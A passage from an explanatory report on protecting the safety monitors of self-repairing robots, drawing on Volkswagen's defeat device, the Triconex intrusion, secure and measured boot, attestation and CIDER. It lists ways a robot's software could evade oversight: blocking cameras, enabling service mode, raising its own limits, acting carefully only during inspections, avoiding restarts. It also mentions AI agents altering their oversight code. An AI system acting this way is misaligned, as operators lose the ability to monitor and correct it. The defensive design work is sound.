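The warehouse robot could have the same weakness in its joints. Suppose its safety controller sends a stop signal to each motor drive over a dedicated wire. The drive's firmware determines how the motor responds, so a new joint module with different firmware might respond slowly or not at all, even if nobody had changed the safety controller or the wire. Cutting the motor's power avoids this dependence, just as Brocker and Checkoway's power-based design does for the light. But a robot that needs a category 1 stop,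 as Digit does, still depends on the drives' firmware until the power goes off.

The more direct form of this route is an update to the safety controller or the recorder itself. If such an update passes through the main computer, the monitor needs its own way to check the signature. Signature-checking hardware has had flaws too, so signatures make tampering by this route harder but don't always prevent it. The recorder must also let the main computer add new entries without letting it change old ones.

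### Cutting the monitor's power

On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216 crashed at Muan International Airport in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The Boeing 737-800's cockpit voice recorder and flight data recorder both stopped at 08:58:50, and the aircraft hit an embankment at 09:02:57, according to Good Morning America's account of the investigators' preliminary report. Investigators had no recording of the last four minutes and seven seconds. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board analysed the devices and confirmed that both had stopped about four minutes early.

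Airliners carry two recorders in housings that can withstand a crash, which protects the data already recorded. But the recorders on flight 2216 drew their power from the aircraft. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reported that a complete loss of electrical power was a prominent theory of why they had stopped. AVweb's *Families Still Seek Answers in Jeju Air Crash* reported that, by the first anniversary of the crash, the investigators had missed the deadline for their final report, and the cause was still unsettled. Whatever the cause, the recorders failed the "every time" condition as it applies to recorders, because they missed the last four minutes of the flight, which included its most important events.

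A backup battery might well have saved the cockpit audio. Such a battery powers the voice recorder for more than nine minutes after a shutdown, according to The Korea Times (2025), and the gap was less than half that long. South Korea's rules required the battery only on aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate after January 2018. In March 2025 the transport ministry presented a plan to extend the requirement to older aircraft when an airline newly brings them into service. It planned to revise the technical standards that August.

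Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes* explains that aircraft already in an airline's fleet would be exempt, because refitting them costs hundreds of millions of won and requires a long technical review. An aircraft like the one that crashed could therefore keep flying without backup power for its black box. The ministry intended to pressure airlines by publicly identifying aircraft that lacked it.

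The plan also left out the flight data recorder, because an aircraft without power produces no flight data to record. Similarly, if the warehouse robot's recorder has its own battery but the cameras and joint sensors don't, the recorder will keep running through a battery swap but store nothing useful. At least a few of the sensors need backup power as well.

How much backup power the recorder needs depends on what the designer is worried about. If a battery swap normally takes three minutes, ten minutes of backup leaves a good margin. But if the main computer controls the swap, it can wait half an hour before fitting the new battery, or switch off the charger that refills the recorder's backup. An interlock that stops the arms whenever the recorder is off can limit the benefit of doing this. An aircraft can't use this solution because it has to keep flying even if its recorders fail. A warehouse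 robot can usually stop and wait for a person, though the interlock gives it one more way to break down.

The safety controller is easier to protect in this respect, because engineers can wire the stop circuit so that the motors run only while the controller actively permits it. Cutting the controller's power then stops the robot.

### Controlling the data the monitor receives

Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests without tampering with the monitoring instruments. To check whether a car stays within the legal limits for nitrogen oxides, a laboratory puts it on rollers, drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds and measures its exhaust. The laboratory owned and powered the instruments, and the engine's software had no connection to them. Regulators assumed that this separation was enough to make the results trustworthy.

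In a September 2015 notice, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that used information such as a car's speed and steering wheel position to detect laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The discrepancy had become known after researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

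The instruments gave correct readings throughout, and nobody had tampered with them. The "every time" condition failed because the instruments measured the car only during tests, which the car's software could detect.

Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. The same month, the US agency told car makers that it might test their vehicles in conditions resembling normal driving. The European Union began requiring new models to pass tests on real roads in September 2017. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States that year, agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accepted three years of outside supervision.

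Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software on purpose, but a robot could in principle learn the same behaviour through training. Suppose an inspector always begins by asking the warehouse robot to raise both arms, and the robot's software loses points in training for any fault found during an inspection. The software may learn to be careful only after raising its arms. The Volkswagen case shows that accurate instruments offer little protection if the machine can predict when people will use them, though it isn't evidence that training produces this behaviour. Recording the robot's ordinary work, or inspecting it without a recognisable opening, avoids that weakness.

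The robot can also affect the monitor's data more directly. Its safety controller may get the arm's position from sensors inside the joint modules, whose firmware passes on the readings. A faulty or altered module could report a moving joint as still. A separate sensor on the joint, connected directly to the safety controller, would reveal the mismatch.

Cameras are harder to protect because the robot controls much of what is in front of them. It can turn its head away from a person or carry a box that blocks the view, and both are normal parts of moving boxes. A camera fixed to the warehouse wall doesn't turn with the robot's head, but the robot could still stack boxes in front of it. The safety controller can slow or stop the robot when a camera's view is blocked, so that the robot gains nothing by blocking it.

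### Handling the monitor

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a robot using its arms to cover, move, damage or remove its own monitor. AI agents have altered code that was supposed to oversee them, but they did so through software rather than physically.

This is weak evidence that robots would leave their monitors alone. Few robots have worked on their own bodies, and people directed the best-known repairs, including Dextre's, so a robot working alone has rarely had the chance to disturb a monitor. The public would learn of a case in a private warehouse only if the company noticed and reported it.

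For a robot that can turn its own screws, like the PR2, Anderson's condition that nobody can alter the monitor by hand has to include the robot's hands. Engineers can do much to protect the warehouse robot's recorder by putting it where the robot's hands can't reach, perhaps deep in the torso behind the motors. They can calculate every point the hands can reach from the lengths of the arms and the angles the joints allow. The calculation has to use the joints' physical stops, because the main computer may be able to change limits that exist only in software. It also has to allow for tools, which lengthen the arm, and for other robots in the building, whose arms can reach places this one's can't.

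The head camera can't be kept out of the robot's reach, because replacing it is one of the robot's jobs. People have to check that the new camera is genuine, points the right way and is uncovered. Seals can help show that someone has opened a housing, though people have defeated many kinds of seal. The designer can also make sure that monitoring doesn't depend on a camera while the robot is working on it, for example by keeping the robot still or in view of a wall camera until the replacement has passed its checks.

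### Changing the monitor's settings or the authority behind it

In 2017 intruders broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, were designed to shut down the plant if conditions became dangerous. They were separate from the controls that ran the process, as safety engineers recommend, and each had a physical key switch. To change a controller's program, an engineer was supposed to turn the key to the programming position and turn it back afterwards. An intruder working over a network can't turn a key, so the switch should have prevented the intruders from changing the safety program.

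Somebody had left the switch in programming mode. The intruders gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and used it to put their own software on them. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that a check between a controller's duplicate processors failed and some of the controllers shut the process down. The plant's owner investigated the unexplained shutdown and found the intrusion.

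The key switch worked, but it protected the program only when people remembered to turn it back, so the intruders did not have to defeat it. The duplicate processors caught the tampering, but they were there to detect faults, and a more careful intruder might have avoided setting them off.

After the attack, Schneider Electric and FireEye advised plants to leave the switch in programming mode only while someone was programming the controller. They also recommended tracking the switch's position, alerting operators whenever it allowed programming, and isolating safety networks from other networks. Most of this advice is about using the existing separation properly.

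A robot that replaces its own joints would need something like programming mode quite often. After fitting a new module, it has to calibrate the sensors and may have to move the joint slowly outside its normal limits. A technician doing this work puts the safety controller into a service mode and takes it out again afterward. If the robot's main computer can switch that mode on, the safety controller is within the computer's reach, however well the designer has protected the controller's firmware and power.

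The alternatives all have drawbacks. A person could turn a key on the robot for every repair, but self-maintenance is supposed to avoid sending someone to the machine. A person could approve each repair remotely, but the main computer must not be able to forge the approval sent to the safety controller. A service mode that ends automatically after a few minutes would not depend on anyone remembering to turn it off, but a difficult calibration might take longer than that.

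Settings added for people's convenience can weaken a monitor in the same way. Brocker and Checkoway mention a Logitech webcam that let users turn off its light. They considered this a very bad idea because any malicious software on the computer could turn it off too. A warehouse manager might want a button in the robot's app that turns off person detection when the building is empty. If the command goes through the robot's main computer, that computer can also send it without the manager.

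The system that controls a monitor may also be far from the robot. The warehouse probably manages its whole fleet from one server, which stores each robot's speed limits and the names of the people who may change them. These records are the equivalent of Anderson's list of permissions. If the robot's software has an administrator's password for that server, perhaps so that the robot can order its own spare parts, the robot can raise its own speed limit. The safety controller would accept the change because it came as a valid command from the correct server.

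## Secure boot and hardware roots of trust

Signatures protect the warehouse robot only if the part that checks them is also protected. On most computers that part is another program, and adding a second program to check it only moves the problem. Engineers therefore start with a hardware root of trust, a small component whose fixed code and keys are assumed to be correct and on which every later check depends. During secure boot, this component checks the first program, and each program then checks the next before starting it, until the operating system is running.

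The main computer handles much of what the monitors receive, including their updates, so the people overseeing the robot need to know what software that computer runs. The safety controller and the recorder are small computers too, and the same checks can keep unapproved firmware off them.

### From fixed code to the operating system

NVIDIA makes a family of small computers, called Jetson, for robots and other machines. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a Jetson with these protections switched on starts in stages:

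1. The processor runs its boot ROM, code that is part of the chip and that no software can change.
2. The boot ROM uses the robot maker's public key to check the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the rest of the software. Fuses in the chip hold a hash of the key, so the boot ROM can tell if someone has substituted another.
3. The bootloader includes firmware that follows UEFI, a startup standard that PCs also use. This firmware checks the operating system against its own set of keys.
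4. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts and can check the robot's other programs before running them.

If a check fails, the computer refuses to run the next program.

A fuse in this sense is a single bit of memory that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a group of fuses with the value 1 (001 in binary) can change to 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not to 4 (100), because the last bit would have to return to 0. After the robot maker burns one particular fuse, the chip blocks most further changes to the others, so software that takes over the main computer can't replace the maker's key with its own.

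UEFI stores its keys in a hierarchy, in memory that authorised parties can rewrite. The holder of the platform key, normally the computer's maker, decides who may change the keys below it. Those keys control two lists, one of signers whose software may run and one of software that may not run.

NVIDIA leaves it to the robot maker to create the keys and burn the fuses. A robot with a Jetson may therefore have no secure boot, and a buyer would have to ask the maker whether it does.

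### Old software with valid signatures

Suppose version 5 of the safety controller's firmware has a flaw that lets the main computer raise the speed limit, and version 6 fixes it. Version 5 still has the maker's signature, so if the robot reinstalled it, every signature check would succeed and the flaw would be back. NVIDIA gives this as the reason for checking version numbers as well as signatures.

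NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a ratchet for its Jetson Orin computers. Let s be the version number in the software and h the number recorded in the fuses:

- If s = h, the computer loads the software.
- If s > h, it loads the software and burns more fuses until h equals s.
- If s < h, it stops starting up.

Because a burned fuse can't be restored, h can only rise. The Orin chip has four groups of 32 fuses for this purpose, enough for 128 increases. A maker that used one a month would run out after ten years and eight months.

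The chip has too few fuses to store a version number for every program, so they protect the version of one signed configuration file, which lists the required versions of the programs that load later. In NVIDIA's example, an engineer installs version 3 of the UEFI firmware, then tries to return to version 1. The configuration file still lists version 3 as required, so the computer stops. Editing the file would invalidate its signature, and the fuses are meant to block older copies. But the computer advances the number in the fuses only if the robot maker has burned another fuse to turn this feature on. Otherwise an older copy, with lower required versions, could still pass.

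Rollback protection can also interfere with legitimate repairs, because returning to the previous version is often the quickest fix when an update makes a robot malfunction. A Jetson can keep two copies of its configuration file, and the ratchet advances only as far as the older copy's version, so updating the main copy doesn't immediately make the backup unusable.

*Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, by Trusted Firmware-M, an open-source project for small processors, describes a more flexible method. Developers give each release a security counter, separate from its version number, and raise it only when the release fixes a security flaw. The device accepts an older release if its counter is no lower than the current release's. The warehouse robot could then undo a bad walking update by itself, but it couldn't restore a security flaw that the maker had fixed. For this to protect oversight,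 developers would have to raise the counter for any fix that affects a monitor, even if they considered it an ordinary bug fix.

### Measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved software. Measured boot lets it run but records what it was. Many computers do this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip containing registers that software can update but can't set to a value of its choice. Before each program starts, the program already running computes its hash and sends it to the TPM, which applies one rule:

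new register value = hash(old register value ‖ hash of the next program)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the robot loads a bootloader A, a kernel B and a control program C, and write H for the hash. The register starts at zero and goes through three values:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(A))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(C))

In a simplified example, the hashes of the three programs are 12, 30 and 5. Each update multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the program's hash and keeps the last two digits.

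| Programs loaded | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (12), kernel (30), control program (5) | 12 | 14 | 03 |
| The same programs, with the kernel before the bootloader | 30 | 22 | 59 |
| An altered bootloader (13), then the same kernel and control program | 13 | 21 | 52 |

The order of updates matters because each one scrambles everything before it. This is useful because a program that loads before the robot's protections can interfere with them in ways that a later one can't.

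The last row shows what an altered bootloader would have to hide. Its hash went into the register before its first instruction ran, and the TPM has no command for removing an entry. A later program could only try to turn 52 back into 03 by adding another entry. This is easy in the toy version, where an entry of 39 works because 7 × 52 + 39 = 403. With a real hash such as SHA-256, finding such an entry is computationally infeasible. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the measurements then begin again from the first program.

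A tampered kernel could report the hash of the approved control program and load a different one, but the kernel's own hash is already in the register, so the final value will still be wrong. Only the code that takes the first measurement could report a false hash without leaving a trace, so it belongs in the root of trust.

An inspector can tell from the final value whether anything differs from what they expected, but not which program differs. The computer therefore also keeps an ordinary list of everything it loaded. The inspector can repeat the calculation from this list, and if someone has doctored the list, the result won't match the register.

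Each approach has a drawback for a robot. With secure boot, a corrupted file can prevent the robot from starting and leave it stuck in an aisle until someone comes to fix it. With measured boot, the robot keeps working, possibly with software that nobody approved, and the record of what it loaded helps only if someone outside the robot reads it and can act on it.

### Attestation and DICE

A compromised main computer could send the warehouse's fleet server the approved register values instead of the real ones, so attestation requires the TPM to sign its answer. The server sends a random number that it has never used before, and the TPM signs the number and the register values together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server then checks the signature and compares the values with those of the approved software. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't reuse an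 answer signed before its software was compromised.

TPMs are starting to appear in robot computers. In June 2026 the German chip maker Infineon (2026) announced that it had integrated one with Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. The TPM is physically separate from the processor that runs the robot's applications. According to Quantum Computing Report, the system hashes both the operating system and the AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a fleet operator could detect that a robot had started with a different model.

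An operator can request the signed startup measurements at any time, but values read in the afternoon still describe the software as it was when the robot started that morning. These measurements therefore can't support Infineon's claim that operators and regulators can verify at any point in operation that the software is genuine and unchanged.

A joint module or a simple sensor may be too small or too cheap to have a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM standard, created the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for such devices. A device with DICE derives its keys from its software, so different software produces different keys and the device doesn't need a register.

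The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, U. When the chip starts, fixed code hashes the first layer of firmware, F, and combines the two:

S₁ = f(U, H(F))

Here f is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from S₁ to U. The fixed code then switches off access to U until the next reset, using the kind of hardware protection called a latch, and passes only S₁ to the firmware. The firmware derives a pair of signing keys from S₁. Before starting the next layer of firmware, G, it computes a new secret in the same way:

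S₂ = f(S₁, H(G))

The next layer gets S₂ and its own pair of keys. The first layer signs the new public key together with the hash of G, producing a certificate that an outsider can check.

If someone alters F, its hash changes, and so do S₁, S₂ and all the keys. The altered firmware can't compute the old keys, so it can't sign with them. Legitimate updates also change the keys, so designers keep the first layer, F, very small and almost never change it. After an update to G, the first layer keeps its keys and issues a new certificate for the keys above it.

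DICE would suit the warehouse robot's safety controller. The controller may be able to reach the fleet server only through the main computer, but that computer would just relay the signed report. It could withhold the report, which the server would detect, but it couldn't forge one. Robots can use the same method to identify replacement parts, though that also raises physical questions about what is inside the housing.

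### What the checks leave out

A signature or hash identifies a program, but someone still has to find out how that program behaves. Volkswagen's emissions software would have passed all of these checks, because the manufacturer wrote, approved and installed it on purpose. Similarly, an AI model might learn during training to keep the robot's camera turned away from people. If the maker signed that model without noticing, secure boot would ensure that the robot ran exactly that model.

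Startup checks also provide little evidence of what happens afterwards. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a running program, the program changes in memory without changing the register. A model that keeps learning while the robot works will soon differ from the weights that the computer hashed. A restart removes changes that exist only in memory, but UBTECH's Walker S2 changes its batteries without shutting down, so a robot like it might run for weeks after a single startup check. Someone would have to make it restart, ideally by a method that its main computer can't block.

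Programs also depend on data that the maker can't sign in advance, such as a map of the warehouse or the speed limits for a particular aisle. Genuine software with the wrong speed limit is still dangerous. Secure boot and hardware roots of trust don't prevent other ways of interfering with a monitor, such as blocking a camera's view.

### Roots of trust that needed repair

In May 2019, researchers from the security company Red Balloon disclosed a flaw in the root of trust in Cisco's network equipment. The flaw affected millions of devices, according to SC Media's *'Thrangrycat' flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable 'Secure Boot' bypass*. Part of the root of trust ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading new configuration data. The code that managed updates to this chip didn't check them properly, so an attacker who already had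 high privileges on a device could change the logic that secure boot relied on.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) that such changes to the root of trust would be persistent. According to SC Media, an altered chip could also block later updates, including those meant to repair it. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019) adds that a successful attack could instead leave a device unusable until someone replaced its hardware. Cisco's advisory, reproduced in Firmware Security's *Cisco Secure Boot Hardware Tampering Vulnerability* (2019), offered no workaround, so owners had to wait for Cisco's updates. Cisco could fix the flaw with an update only because the chip's logic was rewritable, which had also made the attack possible.

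Fixed code avoids that weakness, but its flaws can't be patched. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console and in an early Jetson. Anyone with physical access to a device could start it with unapproved software. Nintendo couldn't fix the consoles it had already sold and had to use corrected chips in new ones. Apple had the same problem in 2019, when a researcher published a boot ROM flaw affecting several generations of iPhone. The need for physical access limited the damage in both cases, but it would offer less protection in a robot that can reach its own hardware with its hands.

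A leaked key can defeat secure boot even when the code is sound. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with a platform key intended only for testing. The key's secret half had leaked, so outsiders could approve their own startup software on those machines. Owners could replace the key because UEFI keeps it in rewritable memory. CERT/CC told them to install new firmware and pointed them to a key-replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners.

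In 2023, intruders published secret keys from the computer maker MSI, including some for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the first startup code on many PCs. The affected computers' hardware contains a hash that ties them to the leaked keys. Owners cannot change this hash, so the computers will keep accepting startup code signed by anyone who has the keys.

Microsoft's difficulty in 2026 was that its older certificates were expiring. Most Windows PCs rely on certificates it issued in 2011, each of which authenticates a public key until a set date. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the certificate for third-party startup software expired on 27 June 2026 and the one for Windows' own bootloader on 19 October. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, confirmed a few days later that all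 the 2011 certificates had expired.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates after the old ones expire. But it no longer receives fixes for its startup software or additions to the list of forbidden programs, so its protection weakens as people discover new flaws. Most personal PCs get the new certificates automatically. Some also need new firmware, which the manufacturer may provide only while it still supports the model. Industrial robots can stay in service for a decade or more, so a robot maker would have to plan for the same problem, and for the possibility that it will have gone out of business when the certificates expire.

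These cases show that a root of trust nobody can alter cannot be repaired, but if its maker can repair it, others may find a way to alter it too, as they could with Cisco's. Designers can reduce this conflict by keeping the unalterable part as small as possible. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse and test, and this matters even more for code that nobody can correct later.

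Designers can also provide spare keys. Jetson Thor supports 16 public keys, any of which can be used to verify startup software, and the robot maker can revoke the first 15. If a secret key leaks, the maker can revoke the matching public key and sign with another. The last key has to stay valid because a chip with no valid keys would reject all startup software, so a leak of that key would be as permanent as MSI's. Earlier chips fixed the signature method in a fuse, but Thor lets the maker choose it when signing the software, which leaves some room to change methods if mathematicians find a weakness in one.

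The warehouse robot can download new startup software, install it and restart, but it should not be able to authorise that software. People should keep the secret key needed for authorisation on equipment that neither the robot nor its fleet server can use.

### Spot and the G1

A Boston Dynamics white paper describes in unusual detail the security of Spot, the company's four-legged inspection robot, covering software up to the 2024 release of Spot 4.0. The first code to run comes from Intel and the motherboard maker. UEFI firmware then checks the bootloader and the kernel. Boston Dynamics signs both with keys that it keeps in a dedicated security device and never gives to outside suppliers.

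All the programs that run after startup are on a read-only part of the disk, protected by a hash tree. To build the tree, engineers divide the data into blocks, hash each block, and then hash groups of hashes until only one hash is left, which they sign. The kernel can then check any block as it reads it, without reading the whole disk. This extends the signature check beyond startup, but it doesn't cover what happens in memory after the data is read. If a block fails the check, the robot stops operating.

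Spot also uses measured boot, but nobody has to check the result. The TPM holds the key to the robot's encrypted disk and releases it only if the TPM's registers match the values they had when Boston Dynamics set up the robot. The registers cover the motherboard's firmware, the firmware of add-on hardware, the UEFI settings and the secure boot policy. If any of these has changed, the disk stays locked. Unlocking the disk requires no password, so Spot can restart without anyone nearby.

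Spot's updates come as a single signed file containing all of the robot's software, and the customer's administrator decides when to install it. If something interrupts the installation, the robot returns to the last release that worked. Boston Dynamics mentions no protection against reinstalling an old release that has a known flaw.

Some software falls outside these signature checks. Customers can install their own programs, called Extensions, on the Site Hub, a server that manages Spot robots. Boston Dynamics encrypts Extensions on the disk but does not sign them, and it advises administrators to consider carefully where they come from. Payloads, the devices that customers mount on Spot's back, are separate computers with their own software. A firewall protects Spot from them, but once a person has approved a payload, it can log in to Spot and send it requests. Nothing separates one payload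 from another, so a recorder mounted as a payload would need its own protection from the others.

Spot's settings are also encrypted, which protects them if someone removes the disk. Encryption protects them much less from software running on the robot, because the kernel has already unlocked the disk.

Boston Dynamics designed Spot's physical protection mainly for attackers who have brief access or can reach only the outside. It warns that someone with unlimited time and a stolen robot might find new ways to break in. A robot that maintains its own body also has unlimited time with its own hardware, so a design like Spot's would need stronger physical protection before anyone gave the robot the tools to open its casing.

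The best public evidence on a humanoid comes from an independent study. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and studied its software. He found that several critical chips had no tamper-evident packaging and that the robot lacked a dedicated hardware security module. Its main processor, a Rockchip RK3588, has little public documentation on secure boot, and he reports that other researchers had found gaps in its chain of checks. Some versions of a common bootloader for such chips also have a flaw that could let someone who alters a device's storage run untrusted code before the signature checks begin. These are weaknesses of the chip and of software often used with it, so they don't establish whether Unitree had turned on secure boot in the G1.

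Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree protects the G1's configuration files with two layers of encryption, one of which uses the same fixed key on every G1. Anyone who extracts that key from one robot can remove that layer on all the others. The second layer depends on identifiers in each robot's hardware, and he could not break it by analysing the code. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) similarly reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot has separate keys for each robot, while Unitree's four-legged robots have had flaws in credentials shared across a whole fleet. Shared secrets are especially risky if robots repair one another, because a single compromised robot could then work on all the rest.

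The evidence on the two robots isn't equally strong. Boston Dynamics described its own product, whereas Mayoral-Vilches examined another company's, and outsiders tend to find flaws that a manufacturer wouldn't advertise. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Prague research institute CIIRC CTU, cautions that direct public evidence on the G1 comes mainly from two 2025 studies by the same company. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids, including the G1 EDU and Agility's Digit, with results from 39.9% to 79.5%, but the scores cover the whole robot, not just its boot process.

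Mayoral-Vilches thought the G1 probably had the most elaborate security of any commercial robot so far. He also credited it with having no hardcoded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared key. Much of that security is encryption, which is a poor substitute for signatures when the possible intruder is the robot's own software. A robot can check a signature without being able to make one, but it needs the key to read an encrypted settings file, and it can usually use the same key to write a new file that looks just as genuine.

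## Forced recovery of a robot's software

Secure boot and measured boot can detect corrupted software, but neither repairs it. Repair is especially hard once the faulty software is running, because it may block updates or never restart. Computer scientists worked on repairing the software of office PCs at startup, and later on recovering small internet-connected devices, such as sensors and traffic lights, that are too numerous for technicians to visit.

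### Repair at startup

In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1996), Arbaugh, Farber and Smith described three ways a computer can respond when a program fails its startup check. It can show a warning and run the program anyway, but the program may be malicious. It can refuse to run the program, but then anyone who corrupts a file can disable the computer. Or it can replace the program with a good copy from a trusted source. They considered only replacement acceptable for important machines such as network switches, and designed a system called AEGIS to do it.

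AEGIS adds a card with permanent memory to an ordinary PC. It checks each stage of startup as secure boot does, beginning with a small trusted part of the firmware. If some of the startup firmware is corrupt, the trusted part copies a good version from the card. If the operating system is corrupt, the PC starts a small recovery system from the card, downloads a replacement from a trusted computer on the network and restarts. Both repairs happen without human help. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated from processor benchmarks that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to startup when nothing needed repair.

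AEGIS assumes that nobody replaces the motherboard, the processor or the trusted firmware. It also treats any newly added expansion card as a fault, because it has no stored signature for the card. Under the same rule, the warehouse robot would reject a replacement camera until someone registered it.

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) describes ways to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains that protection includes checking that updates are genuine, detection relies on integrity checks, and recovery restores the firmware to a known good state.

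One recovery system may not be enough for a whole machine. TechTarget gives the example of a hard disk, whose controller has its own firmware and may need its own chain of trust for recovery. The warehouse robot has similar controllers in its joint modules and camera, so restoring the main computer would not necessarily restore them.

AEGIS repairs software only when the computer starts. Malicious software that already controls the computer can avoid repair by never restarting.

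### Dominance

In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (2019), Xu, Huber and colleagues set the more demanding goal of letting the owner of many devices recover all of them remotely, even if attackers had complete control of the software on every one.

An outside server, called the hub, has dominance over a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. For a set of traffic lights, the time limit might be an hour, and the code might be repaired firmware or a simple routine that flashes the red lights. Dominance goes further than attestation, which only lets the hub check what software a device has.

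CIDER has two components, a reset trigger and gated boot. The reset trigger makes the device restart even if its software interferes, since malicious software could otherwise run indefinitely. Gated boot makes the device start only software that the hub has approved. Without it, a restart might load the same malicious software again.

CIDER's startup code runs immediately after a reset, before any other software can interfere. It then locks its own files and hands the processor over to the device's ordinary software. Because the two never run at the same time, CIDER avoids the difficult problem of separating programs that share a running processor.

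### Gated boot

When a device with CIDER restarts, it goes through these steps:

1. CIDER derives the device's signing keys with DICE and blocks further access to the secret behind them.
2. If the ordinary software has already downloaded an update, CIDER checks the hub's signature, installs the update and restarts.
3. Otherwise, CIDER locks its own files and looks for a boot ticket, a message signed by the hub that approves the installed software for one start.
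4. If the ticket is valid, CIDER sets the reset trigger and starts the software.
5. If there is no valid ticket, CIDER sets the reset trigger and starts a separate recovery program, which reports the software's hash to the hub. The hub replies with a ticket or an update, and the device restarts.

The ordinary software normally fetches the next boot ticket while running, so most starts need no network connection. Each ticket includes a random number that CIDER generated at the previous start, which prevents the device from reusing an old ticket.

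Because of this convenience, attackers who take over the software after it has fetched a ticket can keep control through one more restart, even if the hub has discovered the problem in the meantime.

### Latches and the authenticated watchdog timer

CIDER protects itself with latches, which software can switch on but only a reset can switch off. One kind blocks both reading and writing, and CIDER uses it to hide the device's secret. Another blocks only writing and protects CIDER's own code. Even software with full control of the processor can't switch the latches off without a reset, which returns control to CIDER.

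For this to work, the storage chip has to reset together with the processor. On one of the boards Xu and colleagues used, ordinary software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, so they added a lock that opens only with a secret number. On another, the manufacturer had not connected the storage chip to a reset signal, so its protection stayed on even after a restart. Xu and colleagues fixed this by soldering on a wire.

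An authenticated watchdog timer triggers the reset. An ordinary watchdog timer resets a computer unless the computer's software regularly sends a signal that it is still working. This catches crashes, but malicious software can keep sending the signal. The authenticated version accepts only messages from the hub.

Each time the device starts, CIDER gives the timer the hub's public key and an initial period, such as a day. To postpone the reset, the device's software gets a new random number from the timer and sends it to the hub with a signed report of the software the device started. If the hub approves, it signs a deferral ticket containing the number and the amount of extra time. The timer checks the ticket and extends the deadline. If the hub stops issuing tickets, the timer runs out and resets the device.

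The longest delay before recovery follows from these rules. Suppose the hub stops issuing tickets when the timer has time r left, and malicious software has already saved a boot ticket. The software can run for r, restart with the saved ticket and run for another initial period T. At the next reset it has no ticket, so the device has to contact the hub for an update:

longest delay = r + T + time to download and install the update

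If r is four hours and T is a day, the malicious software can run for 28 hours, assuming the network works when the device needs the update. A shorter timer reduces the delay but makes the device contact the hub more often. With either timer, the warehouse robot needs its safety controller, which must stop a dangerous movement within a fraction of a second.

The hub also needs a signal to stop issuing tickets, and CIDER doesn't provide one when the approved software is at fault. If an approved AI model misbehaved, the hub would keep issuing tickets until someone noticed the problem, perhaps by checking the recorder.

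### Tests on three boards

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three computer boards, ranging from powerful to very simple. They added the timer as a separate small board, whose processor cost less than $3 in bulk. The table gives the time from reset until CIDER hands control to the device's software.

| Board | Approximate price | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a ticket | With an update |
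|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | $240 | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 6.42 s | 15.6 s |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | $35 | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 8.61 s | 20.8 s |
| Nucleo-L476RG | $15 | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s |

The update in this test was only 4 kilobytes. If the warehouse robot had to replace a 10-gigabyte AI model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the download alone would take more than 13 minutes.

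Once a device was running, CIDER had little effect on its speed. Fetching a deferral ticket every minute, far more often than necessary, slowed the test programs by an average of 0.28% to 0.64%, depending on the board. The team also ran ordinary operating systems and simple applications, including a traffic-light controller, for up to a day and saw no interference.

CIDER relies on about 23,000 lines of trusted code. Roughly 15,500 of them run at startup, and another 7,000, mostly for networking, belong to the recovery program. The timer needs only about 200 lines besides the cryptographic library, which all three parts use.

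This is a lot of code by Anderson's standard, which is that people should be able to analyse all of it. Xu and colleagues did not try to prove that the code was free of bugs, but argued that attackers can exploit a bug only if they can influence the conditions in which the code runs. CIDER's startup code runs in almost the same conditions after every reset, and it ignores tickets and updates that the hub has not signed. The library that checks those signatures has been mathematically proven correct. The networking code is more exposed, so CIDER gives it no more power than the ordinary software.

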